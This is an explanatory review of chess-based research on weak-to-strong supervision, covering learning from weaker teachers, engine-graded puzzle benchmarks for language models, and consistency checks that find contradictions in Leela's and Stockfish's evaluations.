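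Models fine-tuned on easy puzzles did well on the full test set, even with the lowest difficulty limit, and outperformed the same models without fine-tuning. They also improved on puzzles harder than those they had trained on, often including puzzles rated 1500 or higher. On hard puzzles, however, they scored about the same as the models without fine-tuning or slightly worse.

The ratings are an imperfect guide to difficulty, because they reflect the whole solution while the models only had to find the first move, and because a puzzle that people find easy can be hard for a model. Still, if perfect labels on easy puzzles do not make a student better at hard ones, labels from a supervisor who is reliable only on easy puzzles probably won't either.

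### What the gold labels made visible

Without the Lichess solutions, the team could only have counted how often student and supervisor agreed. Suppose a supervisor is right on 30 of 100 puzzles, and two students each agree with it on 50, including 27 that the supervisor gets right. On the other 50, the first student finds the solution 15 times and the second only 3 times. The first student's accuracy is 42% and the second's is 30%, but someone with only the supervisor's answers would see 50% agreement for both.

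The gold labels also shaped the method. Burns and colleagues tried bootstrapping on chess because students scored better against those labels when the gap between supervisor and student was small. They say in a footnote that they checked students against the gold labels many times while developing their methods, and held back GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks until later. There was only one chess task, so the largest model was the only part of the chess experiment they held back.

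A developer with a superhuman model would have to choose between direct training, bootstrapping and no fine-tuning without seeing these scores. The choice mattered on chess because some students did worse than the model without fine-tuning, and bootstrapping often did better than direct training. Results on the other tasks wouldn't have shown the developer which option to choose for chess, because bootstrapping helped little or not at all there.

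The easy-to-hard test shows a related danger. A supervisor that could check only puzzles rated up to about 1500 would have found that training improved the model on almost all of them, but could not have discovered that the model made no progress above 2000.

### Repeats with open models

Few researchers seem to have followed up the chess experiment. *Explanation, Debate, Align* (Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama, 2024) shouldn't count as an independent replication, although it describes the same GPT-4 series, chess puzzles from Lichess and 22 language tasks, and reports that PGR is high for small gaps and lower for large ones. Its main figures match those of Burns and colleagues, including a rise in median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. For its chess data, it cites a collection of Lichess games, not puzzles.

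Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, come closest to repeating the experiment of Burns and colleagues with open models, whose weights anyone can download. They used the OLMo 2 and Qwen3 series, with the smallest model in each as the supervisor. Like Burns and colleagues, they trained each student on 50,000 Lichess puzzles and scored the first move. They described each position by listing the pieces and their squares, without the moves that led to it. Before any training on puzzles, the models scored 0% in this format, often because they didn't write a valid move. The team therefore briefly trained the supervisors on 10,000 puzzles with gold labels, after which the OLMo 2 supervisor solved 28.5% of the test puzzles and the Qwen3 supervisor solved 6.9%.

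The main idea is to train the student only on labels that are likely to be right. After the supervisor writes a move, a small neural network called a trust function uses the supervisor's internal activations to estimate how likely the move is to be correct. The student trains on the 50,000 labels with the highest estimates. About 95% of these labels were right when the supervisor was Qwen3, and 93% when it was OLMo 2.

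The table gives the students' accuracy in percent. The PGR figures follow from these accuracies and the supervisors' scores.

| Student | Unfiltered labels | Filtered labels | Gold labels | PGR, unfiltered | PGR, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 1B | 34.7 | 37.4 | 37.7 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| OLMo 2, 7B | 37.0 | 41.2 | 52.9 | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| OLMo 2, 13B | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
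| Qwen3, 0.6B | 10.6 | 15.5 | 14.9 | 0.46 | 1.08 |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | 22.1 | 25.4 | 23.0 | 0.94 | 1.15 |
| Qwen3, 4B | 27.0 | 35.4 | 36.3 | 0.68 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3, 8B | 33.7 | 38.0 | 37.0 | 0.89 | 1.03 |
| Qwen3, 14B | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 | 0.95 | 1.13 |

(B stands for billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model.)

Uzunoğlu and colleagues report a measure called recovery, which is similar to PGR but uses the untrained model's score, here 0%, as its baseline. Recovery is therefore higher than PGR. For the largest OLMo 2 student trained on unfiltered labels, recovery is 70% and PGR is 0.38.

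With unfiltered labels, the OLMo 2 students partly reproduce the original finding, since PGR is much lower for the two larger ones, but the Qwen3 students don't. The largest Qwen3 student reached 38.1% with labels from a supervisor that scored 6.9%, nearly as much as with gold labels. Such a weak supervisor can't have taught it much chess. More likely, the student's chess ability came from pretraining, and the labels taught it how to write down a move, which even wrong labels can do. The scores for smaller amounts of training data support this. The 4B student solved only 4% after training on 5,000 gold puzzles, but 28% after training on 10,000. The models in the original experiment already knew the format, so their gains from training were less likely to come from learning to write a move.

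Filtering improved all eight students, and in four cases the student trained on filtered labels did significantly better than the one trained on gold labels. The significance test compares two trained models on the same puzzles, so it doesn't account for differences between training runs. Those differences may be a few percentage points, since the 4B student scored 38.7% with 25,000 gold puzzles but 36.3% with 50,000.

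Weak labels can beat gold ones partly because the filter tends to keep easy puzzles. When the team chose random puzzles with the same mix of difficulty as the filtered set, but without filtering the labels, the 1.7B and 4B students improved by almost three points, while the larger ones got slightly worse. The test scores are averages over all difficulties, and given the easy-to-hard results of Burns and colleagues, an improvement in the average may not extend to hard puzzles.

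Some of the gold labels were also incomplete. The filter kept moves that differed from the Lichess solution, and Stockfish scored many of these higher. Uzunoğlu and colleagues report that 66.1% of the retained moves led to a winning mate. They counted every move except the listed one as wrong, even an alternative checkmate that Lichess would accept, so such checkmates probably explain many of the apparent mistakes. Replacing the retained moves with the Lichess solutions lowered the students' scores by 0.1 to 1.8 points, so most of the advantage over ordinary gold-label training came from the choice of puzzles.

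With unfiltered labels, bootstrapping from the smallest Qwen3 model up to the largest produced a final student that scored 39.1%, only one point more than with direct training. With filtering at every step, the final student scored 48.2%, compared with 44.1% for direct training on filtered labels and 40.0% for gold labels. This is the largest gain from a chain of this kind on open models, but the chain needed gold labels throughout, because each trust function has to learn from puzzles with known solutions.

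A trust function can work with fewer gold labels than the student would need. One trained on 1,000 puzzles ranked a correct move above an incorrect one 84% of the time, and one trained on 50,000 did so 96% of the time. Transfer to other kinds of task is the bigger problem, since a trust function trained on chess scored only 56% on general-knowledge questions, where chance would give 50%.

### How well language models solve puzzles now

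A chess engine is a useful grader only while it is much stronger than the student, so it matters how well language models now play. Their scores vary widely from test to test.

Wen, Tang and Anderson (2025) built *ChessQA*, a benchmark of 3,500 questions in five categories, from listing legal moves to judging a position. One category has 900 Lichess puzzles with solutions of fewer than six ply, scored on the first move. In another, the model picks Stockfish's evaluation of a position from several options. The correct answer comes from the deepest analysis in the Lichess database. The models they tested had persistent weaknesses in all five categories.

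*Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* (2026) follows their puzzle protocol with more recent models. OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 76.7% of the 900 puzzles and Google's Gemini 3 Pro 75.4%. The scores by difficulty, each based on 100 puzzles, are further apart:

| Model | Beginner | Intermediate | Advanced | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 84% | 54% | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 86% | 70% | 44% |

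These models reason at length before they answer. GPT-5 wrote about 12,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per puzzle. The chat version of GPT-5 wrote fewer than 1,000 and solved 38.3% of the puzzles. The models in the original experiment wrote their move straight away, so repeating it with reasoning models would change how the student answers as well as how strong it is.

Epoch AI, a research institute, avoids published puzzles in its benchmark, *Chess Puzzles*. It generated 100 positions by playing six random moves for each side and letting a weakened Stockfish continue the game. A full-strength Stockfish then searched for positions with a single best move that the weaker version had missed. The program also removed positions where the best move was an obvious capture. In December 2025, no leading model solved 40% of these puzzles, although GPT-5 solves about three quarters of Lichess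 puzzles. Those may be easier, and models may have seen some in training, since the database is public.

Epoch also gave samples of 20 puzzles to five human players. The two best, rated 2400 and 2035, each solved 75%. A player rated 2265 solved 50%, and the other two solved 47% and 40%. A score of 75% on 20 puzzles has a standard error of about 10 points, so the order of the players means little. The samples were also somewhat harder than the full set, since AI models scored on average 5.4 points lower on them than on all 100 puzzles.

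Epoch released a second version of the benchmark in October 2026 and says the scores are broadly similar to the earlier ones. It also says it cannot verify which version of Stockfish chose the solutions, so nobody can trace a doubtful answer to a particular version.

Puzzle scores measure only part of chess ability. *Generalization or Memorization?* (2026) describes KinGPT, a model with 25 million parameters that can only solve chess puzzles. On a large sample of beginner puzzles, it beat recent open language models trained on chess. The paper concludes that a model can do well by matching patterns without a deeper understanding of the game. In a weak-to-strong experiment on puzzles, the student may likewise improve at puzzles without getting better at chess.

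Stockfish gets a perfect score on any puzzle set that uses its own moves as the answer key, so these benchmarks don't show how much stronger it is than the models. The evidence for its strength comes from games, where engines are far ahead of the best human players. The strongest language models of 2025 still missed most expert puzzles. Newer models are probably better, but an engine remains a suitable grader for hard puzzles as long as models fail so many of them.

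GPT-5 missed only five of the 100 beginner puzzles. If two of the 100 labels were wrong or left out an equally good checkmate, up to two of those five misses could be correct answers marked wrong.

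## Chess models that play better than the games they learned from

The students in Burns and colleagues' puzzle experiment had already been trained on many games by good players. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) instead trained models only on weak players' games, and some of these models played better than the best players in their training data.

The paper's explanation is error averaging. Weak players make different mistakes, so a model that always picks the most popular move avoids many of them.

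### Copying the teachers

The paper's theory assumes k teachers, and teacher i plays move y in position x with probability fᵢ(y|x). Every move has a reward, such as the chance of winning after it, and R(f) is player f's average reward over a set of test positions. Zhang and colleagues call it transcendence when the model's R is higher than its best teacher's.

They also assume that a teacher picked at random supplies the move for each training position. A model that learns to predict the next move, with unlimited data and no limit on what it can represent, then ends up with the average of the teachers' probabilities:

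f̄(y|x) = (1/k) × [f₁(y|x) + … + fₖ(y|x)]

If the model plays by drawing moves at random with these probabilities, its reward is also the average of the teachers' rewards:

R(f̄) = (1/k) × [R(f₁) + … + R(fₖ)] ≤ the highest R(fᵢ)

Plain imitation never beats the best teacher (Proposition 1), because the model's accuracy is the average of its teachers' accuracies, and an average cannot exceed the largest value in it. For example, if three teachers find the best move 30%, 40% and 50% of the time, the model finds it 40% of the time.

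### Sampling at low temperature

Most language models have a setting called temperature, written τ, which controls how random their output is. The sampler raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose the model gives three moves probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. At τ = 1 these stay as they are. At τ = 0.5 they become 65.8%, 23.7% and 10.5%, and at τ = 0.1 the first move gets 99.4%. As τ approaches zero, the model always plays its most probable move. (The formula in the paper's proofs is slightly different but has the same limit.)

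According to Proposition 2, sampling at a low enough temperature beats the best teacher if and only if always playing the most probable move does. The proof uses only the fact that the first strategy approaches the second as the temperature τ falls. The proposition doesn't establish whether the most probable move is good, which depends on the teachers' mistakes.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a model at low temperature can play better than its teachers in two idealised cases. In the first, a single teacher usually plays the best move but sometimes picks a move at random. The random moves spread over all the options, so the best move remains the most likely, and a model at low temperature plays perfectly. In the second case, each teacher plays perfectly in some positions and at random in all others. In any position, one teacher knows the best move, which makes that move the most likely when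 the teachers are averaged.

### What a vote corrects and what it preserves

Playing the most probable move works like a vote among the teachers. Suppose three players each choose between a right and a wrong move, independently of one another, and each is right 60% of the time. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648

If three players are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote is right 64.8% of the time. With 11 such players the vote is right about 75% of the time, and with 101 about 98%. But if each player is right only 40% of the time, a vote of three is right just 35.2% of the time, and adding more voters makes the result worse.

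Chess offers more than two options, so the best move can win the vote with far less than half of the votes, as long as the wrong votes are scattered. Suppose 40% of players find the best move in each of two positions. In the first, no wrong move attracts more than 10% of players. In the second, 45% of players choose the same wrong move. A model that samples at ordinary temperature finds the best move 40% of the time in both. At low temperature it plays the most popular move, so it always finds the best move in the first position and never in the second. Adding more players of the same kind does not change this. If all positions were of these two types, low temperature would help only if more than 40% of them were of the first type.

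### The experiment with rating caps

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on about a billion Lichess games from January to October 2023. They trained three models with 50 million parameters each, on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. The models learned to continue the text of a game one character at a time. The text included the moves and the result, but not the players' ratings, the rules of chess or a picture of the board.

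To measure the models' strength, the team calibrated Stockfish's weakened levels 1, 3 and 5 on Lichess by having them play several hundred games against bots with known ratings. Their ratings were 1552, 1842 and 2142, with margins of error of 45 to 59 points. Each model then played 100 games against each level, and lost a game if it failed to write a legal move in five attempts.

At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 reached a rating of about 1500, though the paper elsewhere gives about 1450 for the model capped at 1000. They exceeded their caps only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. The model capped at 1500 did not exceed its cap.

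The ratings are not very precise. By the Elo formula, a player rated 1450 would score only about 2 points in 100 games against level 5, so nearly all the information comes from games against the weaker opponents. If no games were drawn, the 95% margin from 300 such games would be about 60 points either way, not counting the uncertainty in Stockfish's own ratings. A gain of 450 points over the cap is far outside this margin, and the second model's gain of 200 points is also outside it, but by less. *Mixture of Masters* (2026), a later paper that builds on the three models, uses a longer test of 600 games per model, with 100 against each Stockfish level from 0 to 5.

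The gains also started from a low base. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) reports that the average Lichess rating was 1525 and only 5% of players were below 1000. The first model therefore learned from some of the weakest players on the site and reached a roughly average rating.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that the third model failed to improve because its training games were less diverse. They suggest that a player rated 1000 may resemble a player rated 1500 who makes random errors, but that a player rated 1500 does not resemble a player rated 2000 in the same way. To check whether the games were less diverse, they measured how widely players' moves varied in positions that occurred more than 100 times in a million sampled games. Moves varied most in the games below 1000 and least in the games below 1500.

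This supports their explanation only weakly, because such common positions are mostly openings and endgames, and the measure cannot distinguish scattered mistakes from a choice among several good moves. Another explanation is that 1500 may be close to the limit for a network of this size that plays from move lists, since two models with caps 300 points apart ended up at about the same strength. Training a much larger model on the same games could test this.

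### Where in the game the gain arises

Wins and losses show that a lower temperature helps, but not where it helps, so Zhang and colleagues used Stockfish to judge the moves. They took 100 games that the model with the cap of 1000 had played at a temperature of 0.001 against Stockfish level 1. In each position, they sampled 100 moves at a temperature of 1 and compared Stockfish's estimated winning chances after these moves with those after the move actually played.

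| Measure | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Average winning chance | 37.80% | 39.95% |
| Stockfish's first choice | 22.6% | 29.6% |
| Among Stockfish's top three | 44.0% | 54.3% |
| Among Stockfish's top five | 56.3% | 66.9% |

Lowering the temperature raised the winning chance by 2.15 percentage points on average. It made little difference in most positions, but in a few it raised the chance by more than five points. In one of the paper's examples, White has pinned Black's rook to the queen, and every move except one loses a lot of material. As the temperature falls, the model settles on the one that doesn't. This fits the idea that weak players play reasonably well until they blunder at a critical moment, and that they blunder in different ways.

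Stockfish is a suitable judge here because the model is far weaker and did not learn from it. Researchers can use an engine's score to see that a move was good, but not whether the model found it by combining what many weak players do or by some ability that none of them has.

The team claims only that the effect comes from removing errors, and writes that it offers no evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not. Their experiment therefore has limited bearing on a student that is already stronger than its supervisors. Imitating the supervisors at low temperature would at best teach the student the move they most often choose, which would make it play worse wherever its own choice is better.

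### Imitating one rating band at a time

The Maia models, which Zhang and colleagues also used to calibrate Stockfish, provide a second test of error averaging. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg describe nine of them, one for each 100-point rating band from 1100 to 1900. Each learned from 12 million Lichess games between players in its band. The network follows Leela's design but predicts the move a human would make. It uses no search and always plays the most probable move, which is equivalent to a temperature of zero.

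The models do their intended task well. Each predicts about half of the moves that people near its band play, and does best close to the band it learned from. Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues say in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* that every Maia also plays above its band, because playing against Maia 1100 is like playing a committee of 1100-rated players whose individual mistakes tend to cancel out. The bots' own ratings support this claim only for the weakest model.

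| Model | Training band | Blitz rating | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia 1100 | 1100–1199 | 1432 | Lichess, May 2024 |
| Maia 1500 | 1500–1599 | 1498 | Lichess, May 2024 |
| Maia 1900 | 1900–1999 | 1644 | Lichess, June 2024 |

Maia 1100 was rated more than 230 points above the top of its training band, Maia 1500 was level with the bottom of its band, and Maia 1900 was more than 250 points below its band. By April 2026, Maia 1900's Lichess rating had risen to 1686, still more than 200 points below its band. The training bands of Maia 1100 and Maia 1900 are 800 points apart, but the two bots' ratings differ by only 212.

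These ratings are rough because they depend on who chooses to play the bots and on the time limit. Maia 1100, for example, was rated 1582 in classical games, which allow more time. Still, the results on puzzles are similar. In *Testing Maia's Puzzle Performance*, a Lichess blogger ran three of the models on 20,552 puzzles. Judged by the first move, Maia 1100 performed at a 1411 level, Maia 1500 at 1434 and Maia 1900 at 1435. In an earlier trial, the blogger had found that the models usually chose the same move, whether it was right or wrong. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also found that, in ordinary positions, any two Maias they compared chose the same move 65% to 79% of the time.

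Averaging can explain why Maia 1100 is stronger than the players it learned from, but something else must limit Maia 1900. Players rated 1900 calculate several moves ahead, which a network that chooses moves without searching doesn't do. Averaging their moves removes some careless errors but doesn't replace the calculation. More games of the same kind would probably not help much, since 12 million games of self-play were enough for Leela to go from random moves to superhuman strength, as McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg note.

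The Maias also give direct evidence that players share mistakes. When a player makes a terrible move, such as giving away the queen, Maia predicts that exact move more than 25% of the time, according to CSSLab (2020). Nobody could do this if blunders were random. Maia plays the move it predicts, so it would make the same blunders itself. In one of CSSLab's examples, the models predict a tempting but wrong pawn move for players up to a rating of about 1500, so a vote among players below that level would choose the wrong move.

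### Learning from a stronger teacher

In most chess research, the teacher is stronger than the student. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) had Stockfish 16 score every legal move in every position from 10 million Lichess games, spending 50 milliseconds on each move. They trained networks to predict the resulting 15.3 billion scores. The trained networks play the legal move with the highest predicted score, without searching ahead.

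| Player | Lichess rating against bots | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Student, 9 million parameters | 2054 | 88.9% |
| Student, 136 million parameters | 2156 | 94.5% |
| Student, 270 million parameters | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Teacher, Stockfish at 50 ms per move | 2713 | 99.8% |

The students improved with size, but the largest was still 414 Elo points below its teacher. By the Elo formula, it would score about 8 points in 100 games against the teacher. Stockfish also supplied the puzzle solutions, so the puzzle scores may include some credit for repeating its errors.

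The same student had a rating of 2895 against human opponents. This is higher than the teacher's 2713, but the teacher earned its rating against bots, so the two are not comparable. The student's own ratings against people and bots differ by almost 600 points. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that this is because people resign lost games while bots play on, the two groups rarely meet, and bots punish occasional tactical errors more severely. The difference is larger than the whole gain of the model with the cap of 1000, which is a reason for caution about comparing any model's rating against engines with its teachers' ratings against people, as *Transcendence* does. The finding that lower temperatures help is safer because it compares the same model against the same opponents.

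Averaging helps little when the student learns from a single strong teacher such as Stockfish, because its errors aren't scattered like those of many different players. Much of Stockfish's advantage also comes from search, which the student has to replace with a single prediction. Ruoss and colleagues say that their method is unlikely to produce a student significantly better than its teacher, which they see as a safety advantage of supervised learning.

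The smallest student solved 83.3% of puzzles when trained on scores for every legal move, but 65.7% when trained only on the best move. Further tests suggested that most of the difference came from having far more data, since each position yields about 30 scores but only one best move.

Two papers from October 2026 also describe students that remained weaker than their teachers. In *CHSM8* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a model rated 1890 on the games of individual players, including the grandmasters Hikaru Nakamura and Wesley So. The So model was rated 1910 and the Nakamura model became slightly weaker, although both men play far better than either model. A few thousand games per player helped the models imitate a style but did not make them stronger. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) reports much more progress with iterative search distillation, which raised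 a language model's rating from 1782 to 2697 over seven rounds, with one setback. The model was still weaker than Leela, and the paper attributes the gap to the difficulty of putting expert knowledge into words. Each rating comes from only 32 games.

### Teachers who know different things

The proof of Proposition 1 assumes that every teacher is equally likely to supply the move in any position. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption. Three of its four authors also worked on *Transcendence*, so it is an extension of that work, not an independent check.

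Suppose two teachers each answer 90% of questions correctly in their own field and 10% in the other's. On a test that covers both fields equally, each scores 50%. If each also supplies 90% of the training examples in their own field, the share of correct examples is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. A model that copies these examples would score 82% even without a lowered sampling temperature. The model outscores its teachers this way only if the teacher who is better at a question also tends to answer it more often. This may be partly true in chess, because players choose their openings and so spend more time in positions they know.

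Abreu and colleagues tested such conditions with artificial teachers who write about invented people and places. When each teacher knew a random 20% of the facts and believed falsehoods about the rest, a model that learned from 100 teachers answered over 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single teacher. The teachers' false beliefs were designed to be independent, but Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that real non-experts often share misconceptions, so a majority vote is not always reliable.

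They also describe a case in which a model combines facts from different teachers to answer a question that none of them could answer alone. If one teacher knows which town a person was born in and another knows which country that town is in, the model might work out the country of birth. Of the mechanisms in the two papers, this comes closest to an ability of the student's own. The researchers can test for it because they decide what each teacher knows. Nobody has a record of what each player in the Lichess database knows, so when a chess model finds a move that its teachers usually miss, an engine can confirm that the move is good but not that none of them could have found it.

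## Consistency checks on chess engines

The experiments described so far use an engine to grade a weaker player. Fluri and colleagues instead test the engine itself by looking for contradictions among its answers. Anyone who knows the rules of chess can confirm a contradiction, even though no human can tell which answer is right. The team also tried the method on language models that forecast events or judge legal cases, but of the systems they tested, only the chess engines are superhuman.

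### How a contradiction proves an error

A consistency check has two parts, P and Q. P is a relation between inputs that people can verify, for example that one chess position is a rotated copy of another. Q is a relation that the true answers must then satisfy, in this case that both positions have the same value. A model f passes the check if, for all inputs,

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

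If P holds for the inputs and the model's answers violate Q, we know that at least one answer is wrong, even without knowing the true answers.

Suppose an engine scores a position at 0.8 and an equivalent position at 0.2, on the scale from −1 to 1. Both have the same true value v, so the two errors add up to at least the gap between the scores:

|0.8 − v| + |0.2 − v| ≥ 0.6

Suppose an engine scores two positions at 0.8 and 0.2, and the two must have the same true value v. The scores differ by 0.6, so at least one of them must be off by 0.3 or more. In general, a gap of g means that at least one score has an error of g/2 or more, but it doesn't show which one. If v is 1, the engine is off by 0.2 on the first position and 0.8 on the second, and if v is 0, the errors are reversed.

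Under perfect play, a position's true value can only be −1, 0 or 1, so by that standard even a consistent score of 0.5 is wrong. The g/2 rule is more lenient because it treats the score as an expected result and assumes only that equivalent positions have the same expected result.

Software engineers call this approach metamorphic testing and have used it since the late 1990s on programs whose correct output they cannot work out in advance. Fluri and colleagues mostly chose rules without exceptions. Every violation of such a rule is a real error, but these rules miss many other errors.

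### The four checks

The rules of chess supply four checks:

1. Forced move: If a player has only one legal move, playing it cannot change the outcome, so the positions before and after it have the same value.
2. Board transformation: Only pawns and castling depend on the direction of the board. If a position has neither, rotating it by 90, 180 or 270 degrees or reflecting it across a middle line or a diagonal leaves its value unchanged.
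3. Position mirroring: Exchanging the two sides' pieces, with the board flipped and the other player to move, gives the same game with the roles reversed. This works for any position.
4. Recommended move: An engine's score already assumes best play, so it should stay about the same after the engine's own best move.

Leela scores each position from the perspective of the player to move, so in the first and last checks, a score of 0.4 before the move should become −0.4 after it.

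The recommended-move check is looser than the others. Scores drift slightly as a game nears its end, and Fluri and colleagues don't count these small changes as failures. A large change can also occur when the engine correctly scores the positions before and after the move, but the move throws away a win. A violation of this check therefore proves that at least one of the first score, the second score or the move is wrong.

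### Leela's failure rates

The team ran Leela at 400 visits per position, with settings that make its answers almost perfectly repeatable, so random variation between runs doesn't explain the results. For three of the checks, they used 400,000 middlegame positions from Caissabase, a database of master games. Positions without pawns are rare in master games, so for the board transformations they generated 200,000, giving both players the same four pieces. They compared each generated position with seven transformed copies and recorded the largest gap.

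The table gives the share of positions in which the gap between the two scores exceeded each threshold.

| Check | > 0.05 | > 0.1 | > 0.25 | > 0.5 | > 0.75 | > 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformation | 20.2% | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% | < 0.01% |
| Recommended move | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% | < 0.01% |
| Forced move | 6.3% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% | < 0.01% | < 0.01% |
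| Position mirroring | 0.4% | 0.07% | 0.01% | < 0.01% | 0% | 0% |

Small gaps are common, but gaps above 0.5 occurred in only about 180 of the 200,000 generated positions and about 120 of the 400,000 recommended-move tests. In the generated positions, each of these larger gaps means that at least one score is wrong by more than 0.25, or 12.5 percentage points of expected score. In the recommended-move tests, the engine may instead have chosen the wrong move.

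The rows are hard to compare because the board transformation check has seven chances to produce a large gap, and the generated positions look little like Leela's training positions. The low rate for mirroring is probably due to Leela's design. Its network receives the board from the perspective of the player to move, so a position and its mirror image give it almost the same input.

Some individual failures are severe. In two of the paper's examples, rotating or mirroring the board changed the current player's estimated winning chances by up to 69 percentage points. In another, from a master game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended moving a rook to e8. After that move, its estimate fell to 0% because the move lets White force checkmate.

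### More search, and a search for failures

Longer searches make Leela more consistent. The next table shows the results for the recommended-move check.

| Nodes per position | > 0.05 | > 0.1 | > 0.25 | > 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 53.9% | 32.9% | 11.2% | 3.2% |
| 100 | 31.5% | 7.7% | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| 400 | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| 1,600 | 10.5% | 1.0% | 0.06% | < 0.01% |
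| 3,200 | 6.5% | 0.5% | 0.03% | < 0.01% |

Increasing search eightfold, from 400 to 3,200 nodes, made failures only 3 to 6.6 times rarer, depending on the threshold. On a log-log plot the failure rate falls in nearly a straight line, so it is roughly proportional to the number of nodes raised to a negative power. Reductions of 3 to 6.6 times correspond to powers between about −0.5 and −0.9, so halving the number of failures takes two to four times as much search.

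Random sampling finds fewer failures as they become rarer, so Fluri and colleagues also used a genetic algorithm to search for them. It started with 1,000 random pawnless positions and scored each by the gap between Leela's evaluations of the position and of a copy rotated by 180 degrees. It then selected positions with large gaps, exchanged pieces between pairs of them, and made small random changes such as moving a piece or flipping the board. After up to 20 rounds of this, it started again with new positions, until it had tested 50,000.

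With Leela at 1,600 nodes, random sampling found gaps above 0.5 in 0.05% of positions, or about 25. Three runs of the genetic algorithm found them in 0.2%, 0.5% and 0.3%. According to the paper, the algorithm finds up to nine times as many failures as random sampling. One run also found a gap above 1, while random sampling found none. Gaps above 0.05 were less common with the genetic algorithm, at 8.5% to 8.9% of positions compared with 15.0% for random sampling.

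These higher rates show that much worse cases can exist even when the failure rate in a random sample is low. They don't mean that Leela errs more often in ordinary games, since the algorithm selects for positions that produce failures.

### Stockfish with a neural and a classical evaluation

Fluri and colleagues repeated the checks on Stockfish 15.1, which could score positions either with its small neural network or with the older hand-written formula. To make the comparison fair, they adjusted the number of nodes until each version scored about 50% in at least 1,000 games against Leela at 400 nodes. The neural version needed about 81,000 nodes. The classical version, whose evaluation is less accurate, needed about 4.1 million. (The appendix also gives this number as 1.4 million in one place.)

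The team then gave the classical version the same 81,000 nodes as the neural one. The table shows the share of gaps above 0.25 in all three set-ups.

| Check | Neural, 81,000 nodes | Classical, 4.1 million nodes | Classical, 81,000 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended move | 5.1% | 1.6% | 4.4% |
| Position mirroring | 4.7% | 1.4% | 4.5% |
| Forced move | 2.8% | 1.7% | 5.6% |
| Board transformation | 3.6% | 1.2% | 12.4% |

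At equal strength, the classical version had far fewer gaps of this size on every check. It did worse only on small gaps after forced moves, where 15.6% of its gaps exceeded 0.05, compared with 11.1% for the neural version. When both versions searched the same number of nodes, the classical version lost its advantage and did much worse on board transformations. Fluri and colleagues take this as slight evidence that the number of nodes searched matters more for consistency than a well-trained evaluation.

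Two engines can therefore win equally often against the same opponent even though one contradicts itself three times as often as the other. An experimenter choosing an engine for labels would not see this difference in the engines' ratings.

Stockfish's figures are not comparable with Leela's. Leela gives a score of 1 or −1 only when it has found a forced checkmate, while Stockfish's conversion also does so when the estimated chance of a win or loss is high enough. This widens the gaps between Stockfish's scores. Lichess uses 40 million nodes per puzzle, about 500 times as many as the neural version had, so the failure rates in the table are weak evidence of the quality of puzzle labels.

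### Metamorphic tests of Stockfish and their replication

Software engineers ran similar tests on Stockfish 15 at about the same time. Méndez, Benito-Parejo and colleagues (2023), in *Metamorphic testing of chess engines*, checked it on more than 40,000 positions and found notable deviations from every rule they tried. Most of their rules resemble those of Fluri and colleagues, but one requires that replacing a piece with a stronger one, such as a rook with a queen, not make the evaluation worse for its owner. This rule has rare exceptions, because the stronger piece can stalemate the opponent, which draws the game. It produced very few violations.

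Their tests allow for small differences in centipawns. Two evaluations x and y break a rule only if they differ by more than ε centipawns and also by more than δ in relative terms, where the relative difference is

|x − y| / (|x| + |y|)

Evaluations of 50 and 150 centipawns have a relative difference of 0.5, while evaluations of 1,000 and 1,100 have a relative difference of only about 0.05. This makes sense because a player who is ten pawns ahead wins with or without an eleventh.

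In *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, Martin, Khelladi and colleagues (2025) first repeated the original tests and got nearly the same results. For mirrored positions, the violation rate was 30.93% with the strictest thresholds (10 centipawns and 0.05) and 10.48% with the loosest (100 centipawns and 0.5).

They then questioned the set-up of the original tests, which searched to a depth of only 10 ply and often used random positions, composed checkmate problems or endgames. The team interviewed four titled players, who all considered a depth of 10 too shallow for any purpose.

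Searching the original positions to depths of 15 and 20 did not reduce violations, and the rate for mirrored positions rose by about 7 percentage points, averaged over the thresholds. Using only the roughly 600 positions from real games, at the original depth of 10, left the average violation rate about the same, although the rate with the loosest thresholds fell from about 10% to about 1%.

When Martin and colleagues made both changes, searching the real positions to a depth of 20, violations for mirrored positions fell by 7.7 points on average. They also tested 21,000 positions from Lichess games between players of all levels. At depth 20, reflecting the board about its central axis led to violations in 3.4% of cases, again averaged over the thresholds. The rate was close to zero for tolerances above 30 centipawns. Stockfish 16 gave similar results.

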